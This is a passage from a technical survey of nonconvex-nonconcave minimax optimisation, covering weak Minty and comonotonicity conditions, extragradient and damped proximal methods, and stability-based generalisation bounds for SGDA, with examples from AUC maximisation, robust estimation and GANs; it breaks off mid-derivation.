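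A weak Minty solution can exist without negative comonotonicity. The function f(x, y) = g(x) + xy − g(y) with g(x) = x²/2 − 2cos x has a Minty solution at the origin, but its field is not negatively comonotone for any κ. At (π/2, π), the Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Some small displacements from this point barely change the field, and the inner product of the displacement with that change is negative and arbitrarily large in magnitude relative to the squared norm of the change.

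For a differentiable F with an invertible Jacobian J, the simplest test uses the inverse. Substituting u = Jv turns the condition into ⟨J⁻¹u, u⟩ ≥ −κ|u|², so the symmetric part of J⁻¹ must be at least −κI at every point. Gorbunov and colleagues instead test the eigenvalues of J, requiring Re(1/μ) ≥ −κ for each eigenvalue μ. This condition is necessary, but it is sufficient only when J has a special structure, as in the earlier quadratic example. For f = x²/2 + xy + y²/4, both eigenvalues have a positive real part, so the eigenvalue test allows κ = 0. But f is strictly convex in y, so F isn't monotone, and the inverse test gives κ = 1.

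### How large κ can be

For a fixed Lipschitz constant L, the product κL measures how far a problem is from satisfying the Minty condition. In the quadratic example L = √(ρ² + a²), so

κL = ρ/√(ρ² + a²).

This is 0 when there is no wrong-signed curvature and 1 when there is no interaction. With ρ = 1, it is 0.32 for a = 3, 0.64 for a = 1.2 and 0.89 for a = 0.5.

Several papers on these methods write the violation as (ρ/2)|F(z)|², where ρ is the constant in the weak Minty inequality, so their limits on ρ are twice the limits on κ here. Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan, who introduced the weak Minty condition, used this convention in 2021, so their limit of 1/(4L) on ρ means κ < 1/(8L).

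Their method is extragradient with a long trial step η₁ and a shorter update η₂. Gorbunov and colleagues prove that one such step satisfies

|w' − z\*|² ≤ |w − z\*|² − η₂(η₁ − 2κ − η₂)|F(w̄)|² − η₁η₂(1 − L²η₁²)|F(w)|²,

where w̄ is the trial point. Both corrections reduce the distance if η₁ lies between 2κ and 1/L and η₂ is at most η₁ − 2κ. Suitable step sizes exist exactly when κ < 1/(2L), the range that Pethick and colleagues had reached in 2022. The lower limit on η₁ is the undamped proximal method's limit on γ. The upper limit appears because extragradient only approximates the proximal step, and the approximation breaks down for long steps.

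In the quadratic example with ρ = 1 and a = 3, trial steps between 0.2 and 0.316 qualify. With η₁ = 0.25 and η₂ = 0.05, each iteration multiplies the distance to the origin by 0.976. Extragradient with equal step sizes diverges on this example for every η.

These guarantees are for the best iterate, meaning that some point among the first N has a small field, but later points may be worse. For the last iterate, Gorbunov and colleagues require negative comonotonicity, equal step sizes and κ ≤ 1/(8L), and prove that the size of the field then never increases. The bound on κ can't be raised much, because equal step sizes fail on the quadratic example once κL exceeds about 0.136. This matches the polynomial experiments of Grimmer and colleagues, in which extragradient with equal step sizes cycled for A = 100, where κL at the origin is 0.196, and converged for A = 1,000, where it is 0.02.

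No choice of the two step sizes guarantees that extragradient converges once κ reaches 1/(2L). Gorbunov and colleagues prove this with two counterexamples. For trial steps up to 1/L, they use L times a rotation by 120 degrees, which is the quadratic example with |a| = √3·ρ and κL = 1/2. For longer trial steps, they use F(z) = Lz. This field is strongly monotone, but the method fails on it because the trial step overshoots the solution.

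Damped proximal steps extend the range to κ < 1/L. Alacaoglu and colleagues take γ between κ and 1/L and solve each subproblem approximately, with a number of inner steps that grows only logarithmically. Most earlier analyses required the full proximal step to be nonexpansive, which needs γ ≥ 2κ and so again κ < 1/(2L). Alacaoglu and colleagues required this property only for a damped version of the step.

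| Method | Condition | Range of κ | Guarantee | Order of field evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient, shorter update (2021) | weak Minty | below 1/(8L) | best iterate | 1/ε² |
| Extragradient, shorter update (2022) | weak Minty | below 1/(2L) | best iterate | 1/ε² |
| Extragradient, equal steps | negative comonotonicity | up to 1/(8L) | last iterate | 1/ε² |
| Anchored extragradient | negative comonotonicity | below 1/(2L) | last iterate | 1/ε |
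| Damped proximal steps | weak Minty | below 1/L | best iterate | 1/ε², times a logarithm |
| Anchored damped proximal steps | negative comonotonicity | below 1/L | last iterate | 1/ε, times a logarithm |

Anchoring pulls each iterate back towards the starting point, with a weight of 1/(k + 2) at step k. The analysis compares arbitrary pairs of points, so it needs negative comonotonicity. Anchoring's rate of 1/ε is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor, even for monotone fields.

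The difference between the two rates is large. For L = 1, κ = 0.5, γ = 0.75, a start at distance 1 from the solution and ε = 0.01, the bounds of Alacaoglu and colleagues give 1,600 anchored steps and fewer than a million field evaluations in total. Under the weak Minty condition alone, they give 1.76 million steps and about two billion evaluations. Extragradient has no guarantee at this value of κ.

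An earlier paper conjectured that 1/L is the limit for first-order methods, but nobody has proved this. The limit also assumes that L is the only thing known about F. The proof needs γ < 1/L only to make the subproblems strongly monotone, and weak monotonicity with modulus ρ does that for every γ < 1/ρ. The damped method therefore works whenever κ < 1/ρ, which can be a much wider range. For example, let

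f = −0.05x² + 0.1xy + 0.05y² + uv,

where the minimiser controls x and u and the maximiser controls y and v. Here L = 1, ρ = 0.1 and κ = 5, so κL is five times the limit in the table. But any γ between 5 and 10 works, for instance γ = 7.5 with λ = 1/3. This is where a small modulus of weak convexity and weak concavity pays off. It allows proximal steps long enough to benefit from the interaction.

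### Noise, coordinates and other norms

When the algorithm sees only noisy values of F, a short inner run gives a biased solution to the subproblem. Alacaoglu and colleagues correct the bias by giving the inner run a random length. They draw a number I that equals i with probability 2^(−i), run the inner method for 2^I steps, and add 2^I times the difference between its estimates at the last two levels of accuracy to a first estimate from a short run. On average this equals the result of a very long run, but the expected number of steps grows only logarithmically with the length of that run. The method caps I to keep this expected number finite. It needs about 1/ε⁴ samples in total under the weak Minty condition, for every κ below 1/L. Under negative comonotonicity they get the same order for the last iterate, where the previous bound for constrained problems was 1/ε¹⁶.

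These results assume that the noise has bounded variance, which can fail even for simple problems without constraints. If the loss is s·xy, with s equal to 0 or 2 with equal chance, the noise in the field has size |z|, which grows without limit. Alacaoglu and Kim (2026), in *Solving Stochastic Variational Inequalities without the Bounded Variance Assumption*, let the variance grow with the squared distance from the start and still need only about 1/ε⁴ samples. They analyse three methods, each with a different drawback:

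- averaging ever larger batches, which works for κ < 1/(12L);
- nested loops with inner runs of random length, which reach κ < 1/L;
- a single loop with three noisy evaluations per step, which needs κ below about 1/(16L) and a stronger smoothness assumption on the individual samples.

Choudhury also avoids assuming bounded variance. The paper proves that a stochastic extragradient method with one field evaluation per step converges locally to weak Minty solutions when F satisfies a relaxed Lipschitz condition.

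Other work changes the form of the update. In practice, many people train GANs and robust classifiers with several ascent steps for every descent step. Lee and Kim modify this scheme so that it converges under the weak Minty condition, by anchoring the ascent steps to an earlier value of y. It takes about 1/ε² gradient steps, up to a logarithm. (They state the rate as 1/ε, since their ε bounds the squared gradient.)

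Updating all the variables at every step can take a lot of computation. *Primal-Dual Coordinate Descent for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Saddle Point Problems* (Walwil and Fercoq, 2025) gives a method that updates one randomly chosen block of the minimiser's variables at a time, for objectives whose interaction term is ⟨Ax, y⟩. Walwil and Fercoq found the proof with software that searches for worst-case examples. They also analyse a version that updates everything at once, in which both players' step sizes must exceed 2κ. In the quadratic example with ρ = 1 and a = 3, equal step sizes must lie between 0.2 and 0.236. On two small regression problems, both methods converged at a linear rate, which is faster than the theory guarantees.

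The size of F can also be measured in non-Euclidean norms. For the ℓ_p norms with p ≠ 2, the original weak Minty analysis covered only κ = 0. Vyas and Bullins (2026), in *Beyond First-Order Methods for ℓ_p-Structured Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities*, obtain a positive range of κ by using derivatives of F. Their method of order s uses derivatives up to order s − 1 and takes on the order of 1/ε^(p/s) steps for p between 2 and s + 1. In their condition, the violation is proportional to |F(z)|^((s+1)/s). For s = 2 the exponent is 3/2 instead of 2, which makes the condition more permissive near a solution and less permissive where F is large. Each step also takes more work, because it has to solve a harder subproblem.

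### Doing without a Minty-type condition

Zhao and colleagues drop the comparison with a solution altogether and minimise a gap function,

G(z) = max over feasible z' of ⟨F(z), z − z'⟩ − |z − z'|²/(2c), with c > 0.

G is never negative and is zero exactly at the stationary points of the original problem. Without constraints, it is (c/2)|F(z)|². Minimising G involves only one player, so a descent method can't cycle. But it can stop at a local minimum where G is positive, which is not a stationary point of the original problem.

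This doesn't happen for the field F(x) = −x on the interval from −1 to 1, which has no Minty solution. With c = 1, G has minima at −1, 0 and 1, all with value zero, and maxima at −2/3 and 2/3. Gradient descent with small steps therefore reaches a stationary point from every start except the two maxima. One of these stationary points is 0, the worst choice for a player minimising −x²/2, so minimising G doesn't distinguish good stationary points from bad ones.

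In general, Zhao and colleagues prove linear convergence only from a starting point close enough to a solution, under conditions on how quickly G grows away from its minima. For affine fields, they remove the need to start near a solution by following a path of solutions from an easier problem to the original one. This method can't run in polynomial time in every case unless PPAD = P, because finding a stationary point of a quadratic f on a cube is PPAD-hard.

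## Does control of the iterates carry over to unseen data?

The convergence results so far concern the function that the algorithm optimises. In machine learning this function is an average over a training set, but the goal is a solution that works on new data from the same source. Closeness between runs helps here too, because an algorithm that returns almost the same point when one training example changes can't have fitted any single example too closely. Its results on the training set are then a fair guide to its results on new data.

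### Minimax risk on training data and on new data

Let f(x, y; s) be the loss on example s, and let the training set S contain n independent draws from an unknown distribution. The population minimax risk R(x, y) is the average loss over the distribution, and the empirical minimax risk R_S(x, y) is the average over the n training examples. An algorithm uses R_S to compute a pair (x_S, y_S). E denotes an average over training sets and the algorithm's random choices.

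For a single player, the value of R at the output measures success. With two players it doesn't, because a low value can mean a strong minimiser or a weak maximiser. The usual measures therefore test each player against an opponent:

- The weak primal-dual gap is the maximum over y' of E[R(x_S, y')], minus the minimum over x' of E[R(x', y_S)]. The opponents y' and x' are fixed and can't react to the training set.
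- The strong primal-dual gap is E[max over y' of R(x_S, y') − min over x' of R(x', y_S)], so the opponents react to each output.
- The primal risk of x is Φ(x) = max over y' of R(x, y'). In adversarial training, this is the classifier's loss under the strongest attack.
- The primal gap is Φ(x) minus the smallest possible primal risk.

Each measure has an empirical version with R_S in place of R. The generalisation error of a measure is its population value minus its empirical value. The population value is therefore the sum of the empirical value, which optimisation reduces, and the generalisation error, which stability limits.

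### From stability to generalisation

Lei and colleagues call an algorithm ε-argument-stable if replacing any one training example moves its output by at most ε on average over the algorithm's random choices. To see why this limits the generalisation error, fix an opponent y' and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set S with example sᵢ replaced by a fresh draw. The algorithm never saw sᵢ when it trained on S⁽ⁱ⁾, so sᵢ is new data for that output. Averaging over i gives

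E[R(x_S, y') − R_S(x_S, y')] = average over i of E[f(x_S⁽ⁱ⁾, y'; sᵢ) − f(x_S, y'; sᵢ)],

where x_S⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output for S⁽ⁱ⁾. The two losses on the right differ only because the algorithm trained on different sets. If the gradients in x and in y have size at most G, the difference is at most G times the distance between the outputs. The same argument works for the maximiser, and together the two parts show that the weak gap's generalisation error is at most √2·Gε.

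To bound ε, we compare two SGDA runs that make the same random choices on training sets differing in one example. Whenever both runs draw a shared example, the distance between them changes by the one-step factors derived earlier. With probability 1/n, a step draws the example that differs, and the distance can then increase by up to 2√2·Gη. Suppose this happens once, on the first of 10,000 steps, with L = 1 and η = 0.01. The initial distance of up to 0.028G can grow to at most 0.047G if the field is monotone and 0.13G if it is 0.01-weakly monotone. If the field is only Lipschitz, the bound exceeds 10⁴¹·G, which is too large to be useful.

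This argument requires a fixed y, but in the primal risk the maximising y depends on x_S and therefore on the training set. Lei and colleagues assume that R is μ-strongly concave in y, so the maximiser moves at most L/μ times as far as x. The primal generalisation error is then at most (1 + L/μ)Gε. Without strong concavity the maximiser can jump, so their results for weakly convex-weakly concave losses concern only the weak gap.

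### The convex-concave case

If the loss on every example is convex-concave and L-smooth, T steps of SGDA with a constant step size η are argument-stable with

ε ≤ G·√(8e(1 + T/n)/n)·η√T·exp(L²Tη²/2).

For L = G = 1, T = n = 10,000 and η = 1/√T, this bound is 0.11. For losses with kinks, the bound is 4Gη(√T + T/n), which is useful only with smaller steps.

Stability alone is not enough, since an algorithm that never moves is perfectly stable. The training gap of the averaged iterates is at most

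ηG² + (B₁² + B₂²)/(2ηT) + G(B₁ + B₂)/√T,

where B₁ and B₂ bound the sizes of x and y. More steps reduce this gap but let the two runs drift further apart. For smooth losses, Lei and colleagues balance the two effects with T of order n and η of order 1/√n, and obtain a population weak gap of order n^(−1/2), which is the best possible order. For losses with kinks, T of order n² and η of order T^(−3/4) achieve the same rate. With 10,000 examples, this is the difference between about one pass over the data and about 10,000 passes.

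Strong monotonicity improves the order to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, because it pulls the runs back together after each jump.

### Weakly convex-weakly concave losses

Now let the loss on every example be ρ-weakly convex-weakly concave, with values between −1 and 1 and possibly with kinks. Wrong-signed curvature separates the runs in proportion to ρ times the sum of the step sizes, so this sum has to grow slowly. For steps c/t, Theorem 5 of Lei and colleagues shows that the generalisation error of the weak gap is at most a constant times

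((1 + √T/n)·T^(cρ))^(2/(2cρ+3)) · n^(−(2cρ+1)/(2cρ+3)).

The proof splits the run at some step t₀. The chance that SGDA draws the changed example before then is at most t₀/n, and in that case the proof bounds the difference in loss by its maximum, 4. Otherwise the runs are still identical at t₀, and all later steps are small, so their final distance is at most of order (1 + √T/n)(T/t₀)^(cρ)/√t₀. A later t₀ makes an early draw of the changed example more likely but leaves less time for the runs to separate, and the best choice of t₀ gives the bound.

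For T = n, the bound has order n^(−1/(2cρ+3)). With cρ = 0.5 this is n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. With c = G = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the constants in the proof give a bound of 0.87 for 10,000 examples and 0.27 for a million.

The generalisation bound gets worse with longer training. For T = n², it is of order n^((2cρ−1)/(2cρ+3)), which no longer shrinks with n once cρ reaches 0.5. A smaller ρ allows a larger c, which lets the iterates move further, because the step sizes add up to only about c·log T.

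The paper also has a high-probability version for smooth nonconvex-nonconcave losses, but it requires c ≤ 1/((n·log(2/δ) − 1)L), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, the step sizes over 10,000 iterations then add up to less than 0.0003, so the theorem covers only runs in which the iterates barely move.

### When the modulus shrinks along the run

Theorem 5 requires every example's loss to have modulus ρ. In Theorem 6, Lei and colleagues instead use the condition described earlier. The weak monotonicity inequality has to hold only for the field of R_S and only between each iterate and every feasible point, and its modulus ρₜ can change from step to step. However, the losses must be smooth.

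The different order of averaging is what makes this work. The proof of Theorem 5 asks first whether the step draws the changed example and averages afterwards. The proof of Theorem 6 averages over the draw at once, so the single-example fields in the middle term of the distance expansion combine into the fields of the two empirical objectives. These differ in one example out of n, which adds an error of size at most 2√2·G/n. What remains is the inner product for the field of R_S between the two runs' current points, and the assumption bounds it by ρₜ times their squared distance. The result is

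E|zₜ₊₁ − z'ₜ₊₁|² ≤ (1 + 2ρₜηₜ + (L² + 1)ηₜ²)·E|zₜ − z'ₜ|² + 8G²ηₜ²/n + 8G²/n²,

where z and z' are the iterates of the two runs. The proof applies the monotonicity inequality only to the pair zₜ and z'ₜ, so the demand that it hold for every feasible point is stronger than necessary.

If the sums of ρₜηₜ and ηₜ² stay bounded, the generalisation error has order 1/√n + √T/n. For T = n this is n^(−1/2), which matches the convex-concave rate. The constant depends heavily on the sum of ρₜηₜ. With L = G = 1, T = n = 10,000 and a constant step size of 0.01, the bound on the distance between the runs is 0.07 if ρₜ = 0 throughout, 0.15 if ρₜ = 0.01, and about 500 if ρₜ = 0.1.

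A shrinking modulus permits larger steps. If ρₜ falls like 1/√t, steps of size 1/(√t·log T) keep both sums bounded, as noted earlier. These steps add up to about 22 over 10,000 iterations and 145 over a million, compared with 9.8 and 14.4 for steps of size 1/t. The larger total matters because the population gap also includes the training gap, which small steps reduce slowly.

Theorems 5 and 6 do not bound the training gap, and Lei and colleagues do so only under further conditions. One is the two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which each player's squared gradient norm is at least 2β times the most that player could gain by moving alone. A player with a zero gradient then has nothing to gain, so every stationary point is a saddle point, even if R_S is nonconvex-nonconcave. Under this condition, for any algorithm, the average difference between R and R_S at the output is at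 most 2G²/n times the average of 1/β, plus 2G times the average distance from the output to the nearest stationary point of R_S. With G = 1, β = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this difference is at most 0.002 for an algorithm that reaches a stationary point.

### What smoothness adds

Farnia and Ozdaglar's *Train simultaneously, generalize better* had already bounded the generalisation error of SGDA on smooth nonconvex-nonconcave losses. For step sizes of at most c/t, their bound is of order T^(cL/(cL+1))/n, which has L where Theorem 5 has ρ. The table compares the two bounds for L = 1 and ρ = 0.1. Each entry is the power p for which the error bound is of order n^(−p), and a dash means that the bound doesn't shrink as n grows.

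| c | Smooth losses, T = n | Weakly convex-weakly concave, T = n | Smooth losses, T = n² | Weakly convex-weakly concave, T = n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | – | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.28 | – | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | – | – |

The smooth bound is better for small steps and short runs. With smooth losses, two runs that are close together have nearly equal gradients, so a step on a shared example can increase their distance only in proportion to that distance. With kinks, the gradients can differ by a fixed amount however close the runs are, so the proof has to allow for extra growth at every step once the runs have separated. But the exponent in the smooth bound worsens with L, so the weakly convex bound is better when ρ is small and the steps are large or the run is long. For T = n, its exponent is better when cL > 2 + 2cρ.

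Farnia and Ozdaglar state the smooth bound for the primal risk, but Lei and colleagues object that the proof equates the maximum of an average with the average of the maxima, which is wrong in general. For example, let f = s·y with y between −1 and 1, and let the training set consist of s = 1 and s = −1. Each example's loss has maximum 1, so the average of the maxima is 1, but the average loss is zero for every y, so its maximum is 0. Lei and colleagues conclude that the stability argument supports a bound only on the weak gap. The disputed step holds when each example has its own maximising variables, as with a separate perturbation for each input in adversarial training.

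### GDA, the proximal method and full maximisation

For convex-concave problems, Farnia and Ozdaglar bound the generalisation error of GDA and the proximal method. With a constant step size η, the bound for GDA is proportional to (1 + η²L²)^(T/2)/n, which grows exponentially in T. The error of the proximal method is at most 2ηG₁G₂T/n, which is linear in T, where G₁ and G₂ are Lipschitz constants of the loss in all variables and in x alone, respectively. The proximal method reaches an excess primal risk of order n^(−1/2) in about √n steps, up to a constant factor, but each step requires solving a subproblem.

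The exponential growth does occur, for example when f = ⟨x, s − y⟩. The empirical saddle point is then x = 0 with y equal to the average of the training examples, and GDA spirals away from it as it does on xy. The primal generalisation error is the inner product of x with the difference between the true and empirical means of s, so it grows with x.

But the contrast depends on keeping η fixed while T grows. If η = 1/(L√T), the factor (1 + η²L²)^(T/2) is at most √e, which is how Lei and colleagues obtain n^(−1/2) for SGDA with ordinary gradient steps.

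The paper also compares SGDA with GDmax, which maximises over y completely before each step in x. If f is nonconvex in x and μ-strongly concave in y, with κ = L/μ, the bound for SGDA is better than the bound for GDmax when the step size in y is less than κ²/4 times the step size in x. When f is nonconcave in y, the argument gives no bound for GDmax, because a small change in x can move the maximising y to a distant point. These comparisons are between upper bounds, so they suggest but do not prove that simultaneous updates generalise better.

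### What the experiments measured

Farnia and Ozdaglar tested the GDA contrast on f = ⟨x, s − y⟩, the capped 50-dimensional problem mentioned earlier, with 1,000 training examples from a standard normal distribution. SGDA's generalisation error grew exponentially until the variables reached the cap, then oscillated with an amplitude of about 6.2. With the stochastic proximal method, the error stayed below 0.5 for all 20,000 steps. When they added a strongly convex-strongly concave term with modulus 0.1, the error stayed bounded for both methods. The solution is x = 0, and SGDA's error is large only because x is large, so the result reflects its failure to optimise as much as any overfitting.

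They also trained GANs on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, and on the face photographs in CelebA, with 160,000 and 40,000. One version alternated single Adam steps for the two players. The other took 100 ascent steps per descent step, with a learning rate five times as high for the maximiser. Both ran for 100,000 iterations. With single steps, the estimated minimax risks on training and test images stayed close together. With 100 ascent steps, a considerable gap opened after 30,000 iterations and widened until about 60,000. They report these results only as plots, with 2,000 images per estimate. The two versions also differ in learning rate and total computation, and Adam isn't the algorithm in the theorems, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of simultaneous updates.

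Lei and colleagues measured stability by training on pairs of datasets that differed in one example and tracking the distance between the two sets of parameters. One of their test problems was AUC maximisation, which trains a classifier to score positive examples above negative ones, on the standard datasets svmguide3 and w5a. With step sizes of 0.1/√T, 0.3/√T, 1/√T and 3/√T and 25 repetitions, the distance kept growing during training and was larger for larger steps, as the bounds predict.

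The nonconvex-nonconcave test trained a GAN on the MNIST handwritten digits, with four fully connected layers per network and no regularisation. Over 25 runs with a constant step size of 0.0002, the parameter distance rose throughout training for both the generator and the discriminator. Neither test measured a generalisation gap. Growing distances are consistent with the theory, but they would also appear if the bounds were far too loose. Theorem 5 also does not cover the constant step size used in the GAN test.

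### Is the weak gap the right measure?

The weak gap averages over runs before the opponents choose, so it can be zero even when every run returns a poor solution. Let R(x, y) = xy with both variables between −1 and 1, and suppose an algorithm returns x = 1 for half of the training sets and x = −1 for the other half, and likewise for y. Against any fixed opponent the average payoff is zero, so the weak gap is zero. But whichever x the algorithm returns, a best-responding maximiser gets 1, whereas it would get 0 if x were 0.

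The weak gap can be zero even when no saddle point exists. For (x − y)² on the unit square, an algorithm that returns x = 1/2 and a y of 0 or 1 with equal probability has a weak gap of zero. The weak gap in effect treats the randomness of the output as a mixed strategy, so it suits someone who will draw from many trained models but not someone who will deploy only one.

The primal risk avoids this, since the maximiser responds to the actual output. *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?* (2022) argues that the generalisation error of the primal risk can still mislead. On average, for a fixed x, the empirical risk in minimisation equals the population risk, but the empirical primal risk in a minimax problem overestimates the population primal risk because the maximiser can fit the noise in the training set.

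This bias can hide overfitting. Let x and y be vectors with d entries, and let

f = |x|²/2 − ⟨s, x⟩ + ⟨u, y⟩ − |y|²/2,

where s and u are independent normal vectors with mean zero, and the entries of s have variance 1 and those of u variance 2. The true saddle point is at zero. The empirical minimiser is the average of the training vectors s, and its true primal risk averages d/(2n). The maximiser's fit to the noise in u raises its empirical primal risk to the same average value. The primal generalisation error is therefore zero on average, although the learner has overfitted. With d = n, it pays 0.5 more than the optimum, however large n is.

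The paper instead uses the generalisation error of the primal gap. The primal gap subtracts the minimum risk, which removes the part of the risk that doesn't depend on x. In the example, the primal gap is zero on the training set and d/(2n) on the population, so it reveals the overfitting. The weak gap does too, averaging −3d/(2n) on the training set and 3d/(2n) on the population. The paper's primal-gap bounds assume that f is concave in y, so they don't cover weakly convex-weakly concave losses.

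*Generalization Bounds of Nonconvex-(Strongly)-Concave Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2022) raises a different objection, which applies to every measure based on function values. In a nonconvex problem no efficient method is guaranteed to make the training value small, so a bound on the generalisation error doesn't show that the population value is small. The paper instead measures the difference between the gradients of the primal risk and the empirical primal risk at the algorithm's output. If this difference is small, an output that is nearly stationary for the empirical primal risk is also nearly stationary for the primal risk.

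For losses that are μ-strongly concave in y, this difference is of order κ√(d/n) for any algorithm, up to logarithms, where d is the dimension of x. For losses that are only concave, the paper uses gradients of Moreau envelopes, and the difference is of order (d/n)^(1/4). Stability arguments for SGDA remove the dependence on d. All of these results require concavity in y because they work with the primal function.

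### Networks of workers, dependent samples and bilevel problems

In *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) study SGDA on a network of m workers with n examples each. Before each gradient step, every worker averages its variables with its neighbours'. Each worker draws its examples from a Markov chain, so the next example depends on the current one, as happens when data come from a sequence of events.

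The dependence between samples costs nothing in the stability bound. Each worker uses exactly one example per step under any sampling scheme, so on average over which example changes, the runs meet the changed one equally often. Imperfect communication does have a cost. For smooth losses, the generalisation error of the weak gap is at most

4√2·η²LG²T/(1 − λ) + 2√2·ηG²T/(mn),

where λ is 0 for a fully connected network and approaches 1 as information spreads more slowly.

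The population guarantee is much weaker than in the centralised case. With T = mn and η = 1/√(T·log T), part of the bound shrinks only like 1/((1 − λ)·log T). For a million examples and λ = 0.5, this is about 0.14 before constants, compared with 0.001 for n^(−1/2). The smooth stability bound also requires the step sizes to sum to at most 1/(2L), but in the population guarantee they sum to √(T/log T), or about 270 for a million steps. Wang and colleagues assume that the loss on every example is convex-concave, so their minimax theorems don't cover the weakly convex-weakly concave case.

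In a bilevel minimax problem, an upper-level player chooses some variables, such as the settings of a training procedure, and two lower-level players solve a minimax problem that depends on those variables. Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *On the Stability and Generalization of First-order Bilevel Minimax Optimization*, bound the difference between the upper-level loss on a validation set of size m and on the population. They treat three versions of SGDA that take different numbers of lower-level steps per upper-level step, and measure stability on average over the replaced validation example. For the version with a single lower-level step, they also give an excess risk of order 1/√m under convexity.

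The generalisation bounds of Zhang and Yuan assume Lipschitz and smooth losses but not convexity. L-smooth losses are weakly convex-weakly concave with ρ = L, but the assumptions don't include ρ separately, so the bounds don't improve when ρ is smaller than L. The formulation also assumes that the lower-level problem reaches a saddle point, which weak convexity and weak concavity don't guarantee.

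## Which learning problems satisfy these conditions?

Weak convexity and weak concavity usually follow from the form of the objective. Monotonicity holds for a few simple models. The Minty inequality is much harder to establish. Researchers have mostly assumed that it holds for neural networks, but the few measurements on trained networks are evidence against it.

### AUC maximisation

Lei and colleagues write AUC maximisation with a squared loss as a minimax problem with a single number α for the maximiser. Let h be the classifier's score for an example and p the share of positive examples. The minimiser chooses the classifier's weights and two numbers a and b. The loss is

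- ((h − a)² − 2(1 + α)h)/p − α² for a positive example,
- ((h − b)² + 2(1 + α)h)/(1 − p) − α² for a negative one.

At the solution, a and b are the average scores of the two classes, and α is the negative average minus the positive one.

If h is linear in the weights, the loss on each example is convex in the minimisation variables and concave in α, so the field is monotone for every example, even if the variables are unbounded.

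If h is a neural network, the loss is usually nonconvex in the weights but still strongly concave in α. The term 2αh adds curvature in proportion to α, so a single modulus ρ requires bounds on both α and the weights. Restricting α to [−1, 1] does not change the solution if the scores lie between 0 and 1, because the best α is then in that interval. The problem is nonconvex-concave, and methods for that class do not require a Minty solution to exist.

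### Robust estimation

Outliers can dominate an average of losses. Robust estimation limits their influence by comparing a parameter x with a rival y through

f(x, y) = average over i of ψ(ℓ₁(x; sᵢ) − ℓ₂(y; sᵢ)),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are convex losses. The typical choice of ψ that Lei and colleagues give is ψ(t) = log(1 + |t| + t²/2), with the sign of t. A loss difference of 1,000 then counts as only about 13.

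This is a smooth increasing function of a difference, so an earlier composition rule applies. For t > 0, the second derivative of ψ is −u/(1 + u)², where u = t + t²/2, so ψ″(t) ≥ −1/4. If the losses are G-Lipschitz, f is therefore weakly convex-weakly concave with ρ = G²/4, even if the losses have kinks. For the absolute loss |x − s|, ρ is 1/4 on the whole space. The squared loss is Lipschitz only on a bounded set, so it requires a bounded domain.

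A Minty solution exists if one x\* minimises ℓ₁ for every example and one y\* minimises ℓ₂ for every example. Each example contributes ψ' times

⟨∇ℓ₁(x), x − x\*⟩ + ⟨∇ℓ₂(y), y − y\*⟩,

and convexity makes both inner products non-negative. But people use robust estimation on data with outliers, which no single parameter fits, so this proof rarely applies.

### Wasserstein GANs

In a Wasserstein GAN, the generator's weights θ minimise and the discriminator's weights w maximise

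f(θ, w) = average of D_w over real data − average of D_w(G_θ(z)) over random noise z.

Liu and colleagues note that f is weakly convex-weakly concave if the activations are smooth. If the weights and inputs are bounded, this follows because a smooth network's second derivatives are continuous and therefore bounded on a closed bounded set, and that bound serves as ρ.

ReLU activations break the argument. Suppose the real data are normal with standard deviation σ, the generator outputs θz with z standard normal, and the discriminator is max(wx, 0). Averaging gives

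f(θ, w) = 0.4·|w|·(σ − |θ|), with the constant rounded.

For any w ≠ 0, f has a downward kink at θ = 0. For |θ| < σ, it also has an upward kink at w = 0, which is the wrong direction for a maximiser. No ρ satisfies the conditions on any region that contains either kind of kink.

Averaging over a continuous data distribution removes some kinks. If a unit computes max(x − b, 0) with a trainable threshold b, the second derivative of f in b is the density of the real data at b minus the density of the generated data at b. With standard normal real data, this difference never exceeds 0.4. With a finite training set, f has kinks again, because its slope in b jumps wherever b equals a training example.

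### How large ρ can be for a deep network

The bound on the weights matters a great deal. Take a generator with k layers and one weight per layer, G(z) = θ₁θ₂⋯θₖz, where z has mean 1. Let the discriminator be wx with |w| ≤ 1, and let the real data have mean m. Then

f = w(m − θ₁θ₂⋯θₖ).

If every |θᵢ| is at most B, the modulus in θ is exactly (k − 1)B^(k−2), attained when w = 1 and every weight equals B.

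| Layers | B = 0.5 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 9 | 2,304 |
| 50 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 49 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

With three or more layers and no bound on the weights, no ρ satisfies the weak convexity condition. With ten layers and weights bounded by B = 2, the proximal method needs a step size γ below 0.00043 to guarantee that each subproblem has a unique solution, so each step changes the weights very little.

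In their GAN experiments, Liu and colleagues tuned ρ (to 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴) instead of measuring it. Even the two-layer example above has ρ = 1, so their penalty may have been far weaker than the theory requires. But ρ is a worst case over the whole feasible set, and the curvature near the training path may be much smaller.

Bounded parameters keep ρ finite, along with the Lipschitz constants of f and F. The convergence proof of Liu and colleagues also uses the diameter D directly. Alacaoglu and Kim object that a bounded domain is often unrealistic. When the minimax problem comes from a linear program, for example, the maximiser's variables are constraint weights with no upper limit. For extragradient, Choudhury instead lets the Lipschitz constant grow with a power of |F| and shrinks the step size to match, as 1/(c₀ + c₁|F(z)|^α).

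### A toy network

The smallest interesting GAN has one weight per player. Let the real data have mean zero and variance σ², let the generator output θz with z standard normal, and let the discriminator be wx². Then

f(θ, w) = w(σ² − θ²), with field F = (−2wθ, θ² − σ²).

The second derivative in θ is −2w, so the function is 2W-weakly convex in θ when |w| ≤ W, and it is linear in w. It has saddle points at (σ, 0) and (−σ, 0), where the generator matches the variance of the data and changing w does not change the function's value.

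At (σ, 0) the Minty expression is

−2wθ(θ − σ) + (θ² − σ²)w = −w(θ − σ)²,

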